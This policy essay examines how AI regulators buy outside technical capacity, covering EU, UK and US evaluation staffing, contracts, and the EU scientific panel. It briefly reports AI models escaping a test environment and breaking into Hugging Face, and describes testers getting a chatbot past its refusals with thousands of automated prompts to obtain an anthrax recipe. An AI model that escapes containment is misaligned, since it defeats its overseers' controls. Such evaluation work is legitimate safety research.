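# Academic and nonprofit groups as outside technical capacity for AI regulators

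## Why AI regulators turn to outside experts

An AI regulator is a public authority that enforces binding duties on the companies that build AI systems. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These models have many different uses and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Under the Act, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its provider. Providers of the most capable models, legally classified as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have extra safety duties.

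Elsewhere, the nearest equivalent is usually an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI but generally cannot impose penalties. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The United States has a small centre in the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

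Universities, nonprofits and private companies do some of AI regulators' technical work. They test models, draft technical rules and advise on where to set limits. Regulators turn to these groups mainly because they lack technical capacity, meaning the staff, skills, tools, computing power and model access a regulator needs to judge an AI system for itself.

### What a regulator has to be able to do

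When a provider is about to release a model that writes software better than its predecessors, and so probably finds security holes better too, someone at the regulator has to understand the model well enough to say what is new about it. Someone also has to set a threshold, such as the level of hacking skill at which extra safeguards become compulsory. An evaluation then tests empirically what the model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The regulator also has to judge whether the provider's own evaluations support its claims. Finally, an official decides whether to accept the release, demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine.

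Testing is the most demanding of these steps because it requires rare skills, computing power and access to the model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes four specialists at the UK institute trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct questions, but when they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a recipe with a list of equipment. An official who only typed in questions by hand would have seen the chatbot refuse and might have called the model safe.

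Test results also depend on budget. In a July 2026 briefing, the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

Setting thresholds and judging a company's evidence take less computing power but much the same expertise. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at the AI company DeepMind, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the people who write a rule limiting training compute need to know how developers train and deploy models. The final decision instead takes legal authority and a view about how much risk a society should accept, and an official can have both without having trained a neural network.

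### How large the shortage is

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request is a separate offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office can also interview company staff and bar a company from the EU market (ABC News, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

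The unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people when the Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) also counts the unit for regulation and compliance, for a total of 71, and reports that about 40 more posts will be added during 2027.

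If the Commission fills all of those posts, the two units will have roughly 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 in the same two areas. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures are debatable targets. The Office has also had trouble meeting its own target. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160, but Virkkunen's later figure was only "more than 140".

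Britain's AI Security Institute is better resourced. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Its total headcount was about 250 in August 2025, so the "roughly 100 employees" in the New York Times report probably refers only to technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. The institute has no regulatory power, but it has more than twice as many people testing and overseeing frontier models as the European body with the strongest legal tools.

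The American centre is far smaller. Congress set aside $10 million for it, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The UK institute's yearly budget is almost nine times as large at the exchange rate the New York Times used. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

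By November, the US centre for AI safety still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) presented as a worry about the centre's independence.

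### Why governments cannot simply hire

The obvious reason AI regulators turn to outside experts is that AI companies pay technical staff far more than governments do. AI Office vacancies in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, a good salary in most of Europe, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. In the United States, the law caps most federal salaries at $195,200 and a small number of senior ones at $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. People who leave a company for government may also have to sell their shares in it. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, gave up a stake in Anthropic, which makes Claude and has since grown more than two-hundredfold in value.

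Hiring rules make it even harder for regulators to recruit experts. The Commission requires EU citizenship and faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and its recruitment takes so many months that candidates accept other jobs. Applications for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn and was filled only by the summer of 2026. American agencies routinely need three to six months to hire someone even under expedited procedures, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Foreign nationals, who make up a large part of America's AI workforce, cannot get those clearances.

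The UK case suggests that these causes are in good part a matter of choice. The institute's job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (August 2026) lists salaries up to £145,000. At the top grade, close to half of the salary is a "technical allowance" added to the ordinary base salary. The job is open to applicants of any nationality. Some recruits have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work at the institute, and at least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025. A government that relaxes its own rules can evidently recruit a hundred good technical people, but it is less clear whether several governments could do so at once from the same small pool.

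One reason regulators would still need outside experts after any reform of the civil service is that AI changes quickly. The Institute for Law & AI argues that people working at the technical frontier have the most current knowledge, and that keeping hundreds of them on the public payroll at competitive salaries would cost too much. Its report concerns emergencies, where days count, but the argument also applies, less strongly, to ordinary regulation, because an evaluator who leaves the field for a few years to work in government loses some of the current knowledge they were hired for.

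AI companies also hold information that regulators need, such as what data went into a model, how training went and what internal tests found. The UK institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how developers train and create the top models. Its access depends on the companies' goodwill. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, but in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The story came up in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

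The EU can now compel access, though with gaps. The EU AI Act generally exempts a company's pre-release testing, so it was unclear whether the rules covered a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Outside experts address some of these causes much more than others. By contracting them, a regulator can get around pay scales and nationality rules and have current knowledge for as long as it needs it. A contract alone doesn't improve the regulator's access to companies' internal information, because a university laboratory has no more right to that information than the regulator has, and usually less.

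### Who the outsiders are

University groups know their subjects in depth and usually publish their work, though few have the computing power to fully test the largest models. Nonprofits range from small research groups such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to large institutions such as RAND and MITRE, which run federally funded research centres. For-profit specialists sell testing or data. One of them, Scale, published a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for chemistry risks through a partnership with the American centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Consultancies mostly contribute surveys, cost estimates and project management, and often hire or subcontract technical specialists.

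An outside group acts as an external evaluator when it tests a model from a provider it is independent of. Lawfare describes the AI Office's unit as small and the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as "thinner still". AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, so a regulator looking for experts often finds people who work for the firms it oversees, used to work for them, or may soon do so.

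### Four kinds of help

These suppliers provide advice, drafting, testing and verification. These services differ most in how much of the final decision stays with the regulator.

When outside experts only advise, officials keep nearly all of the authority to decide. An official may ignore an expert's opinion, although some advisers, such as the EU's 60-member scientific panel, have a formal legal role that makes them harder to ignore.

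Outsiders sometimes draft a code, a standard or a report, which a public body then adopts, amends or rejects. For example, independent experts prepared the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The regulator makes the final decision, but a short-staffed office is unlikely to reopen the hundreds of details that the drafters have settled.

Testing can show, for example, that a model can complete a particular attack under certain conditions. The Commission has put this kind of evaluation work out to tender. The regulator still decides how to act on a finding, but if it cannot repeat the test, it has little basis for disputing the finding.

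Verification gives outside experts the largest role. An outside body checks a provider against set criteria, and the law or the regulator relies on the result. Under some proposals for licensed verifiers, a pass would count as evidence of compliance or bring legal protection. The regulator would decide which verifiers to license, and they would in effect make the decisions about individual models.

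### The expert whose work the regulator cannot check

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to do something the principal cannot fully observe or assess. For example, a homeowner who hires an electrician cannot easily tell before the job whether the electrician is competent, or afterwards whether the wiring behind the wall is sound. The agent may cut corners or be less capable than it seemed.

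The quality of AI testing is especially hard for a regulator to judge. Suppose an evaluator reports that it could not get a model to help with a bioweapon. The model's safeguards may be strong, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough, had enough computing power or known the right technique. The report can look the same in all of these cases. Regulators in many fields learn about bad inspectors when something breaks, but the harms that AI tests look for are expected to be rare, so poor work could pass unnoticed for years. The usual remedy is to have a competent person review the work, but the regulator hired outside experts because it lacked that skill. A second evaluator helps, provided the two do not make the same mistakes. A few in-house specialists who can rerun part of a test and ask probing questions about the rest also help.

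An outside evaluator may also depend on the provider whose model it tests. It needs the provider's permission to access an unreleased model, unless the law compels access, and the provider is often the one paying. An evaluator that depends on a provider for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies choose, though "entirely" is too strong given the UK institute's testing.

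When that incentive distorts the rules themselves, the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation favours a special interest over the public interest. Shared careers and hearing mostly one side's arguments can be enough to cause it, even without bribery. A blind spot is a risk that evaluators miss because their methods, training or assumptions do not lead them to look for it. Even honest experts have blind spots, and experts with the same background may all have the same one.

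Legitimacy is the rightful standing to make decisions that bind other people. A public authority gets it from law and from answering to elected institutions. An outside expert can be independent and correct about a model's abilities and still lack the standing to decide how much danger the public should live with.

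## Hiring outside groups to build and run evaluations

A regulator that can't produce its own evaluations can buy them by describing the work it needs, comparing bids and signing a contract. The AI Office did this in 2025 with a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", worth about €9 million. Britain and the United States have bought evaluations in smaller purchases, and their procurement records show more clearly what each one cost.

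### The AI Office's tender

MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the Commission gave notice of the tender at the start of May 2025. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that bids were due on 25 August and that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. At least one winner held its first meeting with the AI Office in January 2026, eight months after the notice, which is fast for a public tender but longer than AI companies take to release new models.

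In its notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the Commission asks contractors to support its enforcement work under Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the AI Act. (Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which is a separate route from a purchase contract.)

The Commission split the tender into six lots, and organisations could bid for each one separately. Five lots each cover a type of systemic risk, and the sixth covers software for running tests. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists a value for each lot, and these add up to the €9,080,000 total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The lot values come from the call, so the prices in the signed contracts may differ.

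| Lot | Subject | Value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not publicly known |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not publicly known |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead not publicly known; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with partners |
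| 6 | Interface for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not publicly known |

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for the engineering of evaluations. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, for whoever leads the manipulation lot.

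The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its first code of practice for general-purpose models. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the group Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and it expects the project to run until the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, February 2026).

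There seems to be no public announcement of who won the cyber, loss-of-control and interface lots, which make up more than half of the money. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the people testing models for cyberattack skills also work for the companies that make them.

### From workshop to report

The five risk lots involve nearly the same tasks, though in different amounts. The work starts with workshops in which the contractor and the AI Office build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a particular harm. For biological risk, they might imagine a person with basic laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus. They would work out where such a person usually gets stuck and which of those obstacles a chatbot's advice could remove.

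The workshops produce risk scenarios and thresholds. A threshold might be the score on a set of laboratory questions above which the AI Office treats a scenario as realistic. If the threshold is too high, every model passes, however good the later tests are. The AI Office has the final say on where to set it, but the contractor will have a lot of influence because it knows more about viruses and language models than most of the officials involved.

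The contractor then assembles tests for each scenario. Some are already public and only need fitting into the framework. Others are new, and the Commission wants to keep these to itself, because a company can train a model on questions it has seen, by accident or on purpose. The model then scores well even though it is just as dangerous as before.

For its share of the CBRN lot, SecureBio will use existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write custom ones for threats that these don't cover (SecureBio, 2026). It will also give human experts the same questions, a step called human baselining, to help interpret models' scores. A model's score of 40% would be alarming if trained virologists averaged 25% on those questions, but much less so if they averaged 90%.

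For each risk, the contractor also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template. Without them, two evaluations of the same model may not be comparable. A useful report has to record which version of the model the testers ran, which tools it had, how many attempts it got, how much computing power they used and who graded the answers. A change in just one of these can change the result, as the UK institute's warning about low-budget tests showed.

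The AI Office can order more complex work as needed, and the notice mentions red-teaming and uplift studies. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with an AI model's help and another attempts it without, and the difference in their results is the uplift. This addresses a regulator's question more directly than a written test does, but it takes far more time and people.

Contractors also regularly brief the AI Office on new models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation techniques (methods of drawing out a model's full abilities). For a small office, these briefings may be one of the most useful parts of the contract. For example, an official who learns of a better elicitation technique knows to distrust an earlier company report that didn't use it.

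The sixth lot provides shared software, support for cloud computing and a method for testing models as agents that browse the web or operate a computer. If this lot runs late, contractors on the other lots can still write questions, but the AI Office will find it harder to run the more realistic tests itself.

### What €600,000 a year buys

The CBRN lot is worth about €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year. Split equally among the six organisations that share it, that would be €100,000 each a year, though the lead and its two partners presumably take more than the subcontractors.

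€600,000 would employ roughly five AI strategy researchers for a year, based on a budget by Marcus A. Davis, chief executive of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, and his colleagues. They budgeted $270,000 for two researchers, including some publishing and meeting costs, and the euro is worth about $1.15. People who can build evaluations usually cost more. At the UK institute's top advertised salary of £145,000, the same sum would cover three or four people, not counting pensions, computing or payments to the experts who answer baseline questions.

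Those few people have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which require different specialists. They also have to hold the workshops, write the private tests, do red-teaming on request and brief the Commission.

British prices suggest how far the EU's money will go. The UK institute awarded a £950,000 contract for test questions, grading rubrics and expert baselines, mainly in chemistry, according to a notice headed with its initials, AISI. That is about 60% of what the EU has set aside for all CBRN work over three years. The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), paid the company Pattern Labs £459,000 under a nine-month contract for a plan and a set of cyberattack evaluations (DSIT (2024)). A year of the EU's CBRN lot would cover roughly one contract of that size.

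The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its contractors also draw on earlier work and other funding. SecureBio had built the Virology Capabilities Test before it won the contract, and FAR.AI announced in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it had raised more than $30 million from other sources. The Commission is in effect paying to adapt work that other funders made possible. It gets more expertise than €1.8 million would normally buy, but it has less influence over any work the contract doesn't specify.

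With this budget, the AI Office can probably get a sound set of risk models, a few good private tests and occasional red-teaming. It can't get a thorough evaluation of every major model on every CBRN threat, especially if each new release needs fresh tests. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the EU has since promised to "step up its capacity" to evaluate frontier AI before release.

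### How Britain buys evaluations

DSIT's largest known evaluation contract went to Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. It is worth £5 million, up from the ministry's first estimate of £2.5 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). That is more than 60% of the value of the whole EU tender.

Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. The official form still lists the award under contracts made without a published call for competition, because DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of pre-approved suppliers from which a department can invite offers without starting a full public tender.

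DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. If each is marked out of 100, a ten-point lead on quality offsets a 35-point deficit on price. This weighting suits evaluations, where a cheap, careless test is worse than none, but it works only if the buyer can recognise quality. The UK institute has enough technical staff to read a proposal and spot a weak method. A buyer without such staff would have to judge by the bidder's reputation and the polish of its documents.

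DSIT says little about what the £5 million pays for beyond "high quality research and evaluations" to support decisions about AI security. Rethink Priorities is best known for research on animal welfare, global health and how to set priorities among charities, so it is a surprising choice for cyber tests. It also has a Special Projects team that handles payroll, hiring and contracts for other groups. In 2023 these included the AI evaluator Apollo Research, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filing. For 2025, Davis and his colleagues list "1 service-based contract" among the team's work without naming the client.

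In an earlier order, from December 2024, DSIT hired Rethink Priorities to build private "capture the flag" tests, in which a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The order form, DSIT's *Private Capture the Flag Evaluations* (2024), names the firm Crystal Peak as key subcontractor. In both cases, Rethink Priorities seems likely to have provided the legal and administrative structure while specialists did much of the technical work, though the public documents don't settle this. If so, DSIT got access to people who might never have bid on their own, but the name on a contract may reveal little about who wrote the test.

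The order form for the capture-the-flag contract uses £817,500 to calculate liability, while the later award notice gives £545,000 (DSIT (2025)). The contract was for four months, with a possible two-month extension. The smaller figure probably covers four months and the larger one six, since both then come to exactly £136,250 a month. Four months of this work cost slightly more than a full year of the EU's CBRN lot.

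DSIT has also awarded contracts without competition. In early 2024 it paid Rethink Priorities to create suites of evaluation tasks, saying that for technical reasons nobody else could supply them (DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks ('evals') to use in the evaluation of AI*). The price rose by exactly 50%, from £155,011.76 to £232,517.64, when DSIT extended the work, which still lasted less than three months in total (Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of contracts). A second direct award to the same nonprofit, for forecasting AI developments, also rose by exactly 50%, from £44,134 to £66,201 (Contracts Finder (2024)).

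The practice goes back to the institute's predecessor, a government taskforce, which hired the security company Trail of Bits in September 2023 to develop cyber evaluations for £406,100. The published reason was a "unique capability" (Find a Tender), and the contract ran for six weeks (Contracts Finder (2023)). The taskforce had good reasons to hurry in 2023, when it was new and hardly anyone had built such tests. The claim that only one supplier could do the job is harder to accept two years later, after a broader contract attracted 18 bids.

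Britain has even outsourced some of the buying of evaluations. In October 2024 DSIT gave the firm Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, aiming to "massively" increase the number the institute could use (DSIT (2025)). The sum presumably includes money for the people who wrote the tests. A fund like this can reach individual researchers who would never bid for a government contract, but it puts another organisation between the institute and them.

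### American agreements without guaranteed work

The American centre, then called CAISI, chose a looser arrangement for chemical and biological tests. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for offers in April 2025. In the solicitation, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, NIST warned bidders that it could not make an award until it had approvals required by the administration's cost-cutting programme.

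In August NIST signed agreements with five suppliers: SecureBio, the research institute Battelle, the consultancy Deloitte, Frontier Design Group and Signature Science. The award notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), sets a ceiling of $3 million and a term of one year, with four optional one-year extensions.

Under a basic ordering agreement, the government and the supplier settle the terms in advance, and the government pays only for the tasks it later orders. The agreement's ceiling therefore doesn't commit the government to spending that amount. SecureBio received one order, worth $331,800, in October 2025, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. The American approach lets an agency order a test quickly from a supplier it has already vetted, without committing to three years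 of work that may go out of date. The supplier carries the risk, because it can't hire a virologist based on an order that may never come.

### Who bids

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained in July 2025 that AI tenders worth millions kept going to "the same standard consultants". SamuelK said consultancies win because they know the paperwork and AI safety groups don't apply. SamuelK had a commercial interest in persuading safety groups to bid, but the obstacles were real. A bidder needed at least one substantial reference project, and SamuelK advised any organisation with fewer than 15 people to find a partner.

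The known results of the EU tender support only part of the complaint. Specialists won the CBRN lot by forming a consortium, and a consultancy with academic partners won the sociotechnical lot. Consultancies aren't necessarily a bad choice for that subject, which depends on surveys, law and social science as much as on machine learning.

In the British records, the number of bidders seems to depend partly on how the buyer defines the job. A broad partnership worth £5 million attracted 18 offers. Narrow tasks worth tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds went to a single supplier, sometimes because the ministry asked only one. DSIT has tried to increase the number of suppliers by contracting a series of partners to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" (DSIT (2025)). That takes time, and until it works, a regulator unhappy with its evaluator may have few alternatives. Some organisations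 also appear in several of these contracts, which limits how independent a second opinion can be.

### Tests that outsiders cannot check

The Commission has good reason to keep its new tests private, but secrecy removes the usual way of finding mistakes in them. When researchers publish a test, others can discover that an answer is wrong, a question is trivial, or a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. If only the contractor and the AI Office see the questions, the short-staffed Office has to find these errors itself.

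Public tests bring back the problem that secrecy was meant to solve. *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe's (2026) summary of SecureBio's year, reports that all the leading AI companies have cited SecureBio's evaluations and that several have licensed them. The ready-made tests SecureBio brings to the AI Office may therefore include some that the companies already know well. A low score on such a test is weaker evidence of safety than a low score on a new one. Mueller and Donoughe also say that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is an open question, and this applies to both public and private tests.

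A private test may also cause legal trouble. A company facing a fine or restriction because of a test result would presumably ask to see the questions. If the AI Office shows them, it can no longer rely on that test. If it refuses, it has to defend the penalty with evidence the company can't examine.

The obvious compromise is to have another expert review the tests in confidence. DSIT did something similar in October 2025, when it paid SaferAI £63,542.92, also without competition, to review the UK institute's methods for assessing risk (DSIT's *Justification* (2025)). The price was little more than 1% of the Rethink Priorities contract, so it can hardly have covered rerunning many evaluations. A review of methods is more likely to find a missing scenario or a badly justified threshold than the 30 wrong answers in a file of 500 questions.

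### What remains when the contract ends

At the end of 2028 the AI Office should have a collection of risk models, private tests, procedures and software. It can keep running the automated tests, but they will become outdated as models get better at the tasks and new tools change what counts as a fair test. Whoever updates them will need to know why the original authors chose some questions and dropped others, and much of that knowledge never gets into a report. An experienced red-teamer may suspect that a model can do more than its answers show and try a different approach, without being able to write down a rule for when to do so.

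British contracts have been much shorter, and the government's financial year, which ends on 31 March, has shaped some of them. Both of Rethink Priorities' direct awards ended in the last days of March 2024. The Smarter Society contract ended on 31 March 2025, as did a £298,630 contract with the AI company Faculty for work on safeguards (DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024)). DSIT had no approved budget for the year after the capture-the-flag order began, so it added a clause that let either side stop at the end of March. A team that may have to disband after four months has little reason to document its work for the next team.

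Renewing with the same supplier is one way to avoid starting again. The four known British contracts with Rethink Priorities were all awarded within about eighteen months and are worth at least £5.8 million in total. Using the same supplier may well have saved the institute from explaining its needs to a new team each time. It also gives that supplier an advantage that grows with every renewal, because rivals haven't seen the private tests they would have to maintain.

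Regulators can instead require contractors to share their knowledge as part of the job. Pattern Labs had to advise the UK institute on how to use the tests it built and to comment on evaluations from other sources. In the EU, joint workshops and regular briefings bring contractors and officials together over three years. How much the officials learn from these meetings depends on whether any of the AI Office's few evaluators have time to run the tests themselves.

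## Expert panels with legal powers

Contractors test what the AI Office pays them to test, but the AI Act also lets experts raise dangers that the Office hasn't asked about. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

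The Commission set out the details in two implementing regulations, which are binding rules for putting a law into practice. Regulation 2025/454 covers the panel, and Regulation 2026/1755 covers evaluations and the procedure for fines.

### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel to have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, so they don't represent an employer and can't send a colleague in their place. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), which has a professor on the panel. The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

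The regulation also sets nationality quotas. If suitable candidates apply, each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) must have between one and three members. Their nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. The member list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* includes 49 of them. Every EU country has a member, and seven countries have the full three. The other 11 members include two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

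A panel chosen only for skill at testing frontier models would probably have more members from Britain and the United States, where most of the leading companies and evaluators are based. Even so, the quotas are looser than the Commission's hiring rules, which require EU citizenship. Thirteen members are listed with non-EU nationalities, so the panel gives the AI Office access to people it probably couldn't employ.

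Most members work in academia. According to the University of Cambridge, five of them, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

### Pay and declarations of interest

Panel members receive no salary. The Commission pays them by the task, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested and on which they serve as rapporteur (the person who leads the work) or contributor. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors, so most members will be unpaid most of the time, apart from travel expenses.

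Members can also start work on their own initiative, including work on an alert, but the regulation provides no pay for this. That is a weakness, because an independent panel is most useful when it documents dangers that the AI Office has overlooked, and experts would apparently have to do that work for free.

Every applicant has to fill in a declaration of interest, which lists ties that could bias their judgement or appear to. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancy, advisory boards, research funding and public positions over the past five years. It also covers patents, current investments of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the field, and the interests of the applicant's spouse, children and parents.

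The Commission decides whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, the Commission can reject the applicant or exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. It publishes members' declarations but takes technical steps to keep them out of search results.

The only outright ban is on current ties. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past ties must be disclosed, but a researcher could still apply to the panel a week after leaving an AI company.

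### A secretariat inside the regulator

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat looks for conflicts of interest and checks that members follow the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel can adopt only with the secretariat's agreement. Members recommend a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, but the Commission appoints them. The Commission also chooses the experts for each task, after consulting the chair, and it can dismiss a member who no longer meets the independence or confidentiality rules.

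Sixty people with other jobs could hardly function without this support, but it makes the panel dependent on the office it is supposed to warn. Alessandro Abate of Oxford is in a particularly awkward position. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* identifies him as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, a long-vacant post, and the Commission's panel list still included him in November.

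The Act forbids members from taking instructions from anyone, but the specific bans on outside ties cover ties to AI companies, not to the Commission. Abate could therefore vote on a panel alert and then advise the Office on how to respond, unless he recused himself from one of these roles.

### How an alert works

The panel can issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The alert must identify the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

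A simple majority of the panel's members, 31 out of 60, must approve a formal warning about a company. The rule counts all members, not just those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If 15 members miss the vote, 31 of the remaining 45 must agree, which is more than two-thirds. The regulation allows the panel's voting rules to include a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing, but relying on silence would be awkward for a formal warning that names a company.

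The Commission justifies the majority rule by citing the possible consequences for the provider. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, also favoured a simple majority in its *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts*, partly because European members would then have the deciding vote.

The rule is a greater obstacle for specialists. If four members who work on biological threats find that a new model can guide an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure, they need to persuade at least 27 colleagues. Those colleagues include lawyers, computer scientists and experts on manipulation, and most can't judge the biology for themselves. This requirement filters out weak alerts, but it could also delay a correct one.

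Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. It can pause this period by asking for more information. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Office may demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model or request changes. If it takes one of these steps, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on that step. Otherwise the Office closes the alert.

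The regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert. The list of documents that the secretariat must publish covers the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention alerts. The public might therefore never learn that the Office had received an alert and closed it.

The AI Office can also use its powers without an alert from the panel. An alert mainly requires the Office to decide by a deadline, with a written record that would be embarrassing if the danger later proved real. That gives the panel more influence than an ordinary advisory committee, but the panel can't order a test, restrict a model or fine anyone.

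### Asking for a company's documents

The panel can't demand information from a company directly. A rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand it, if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

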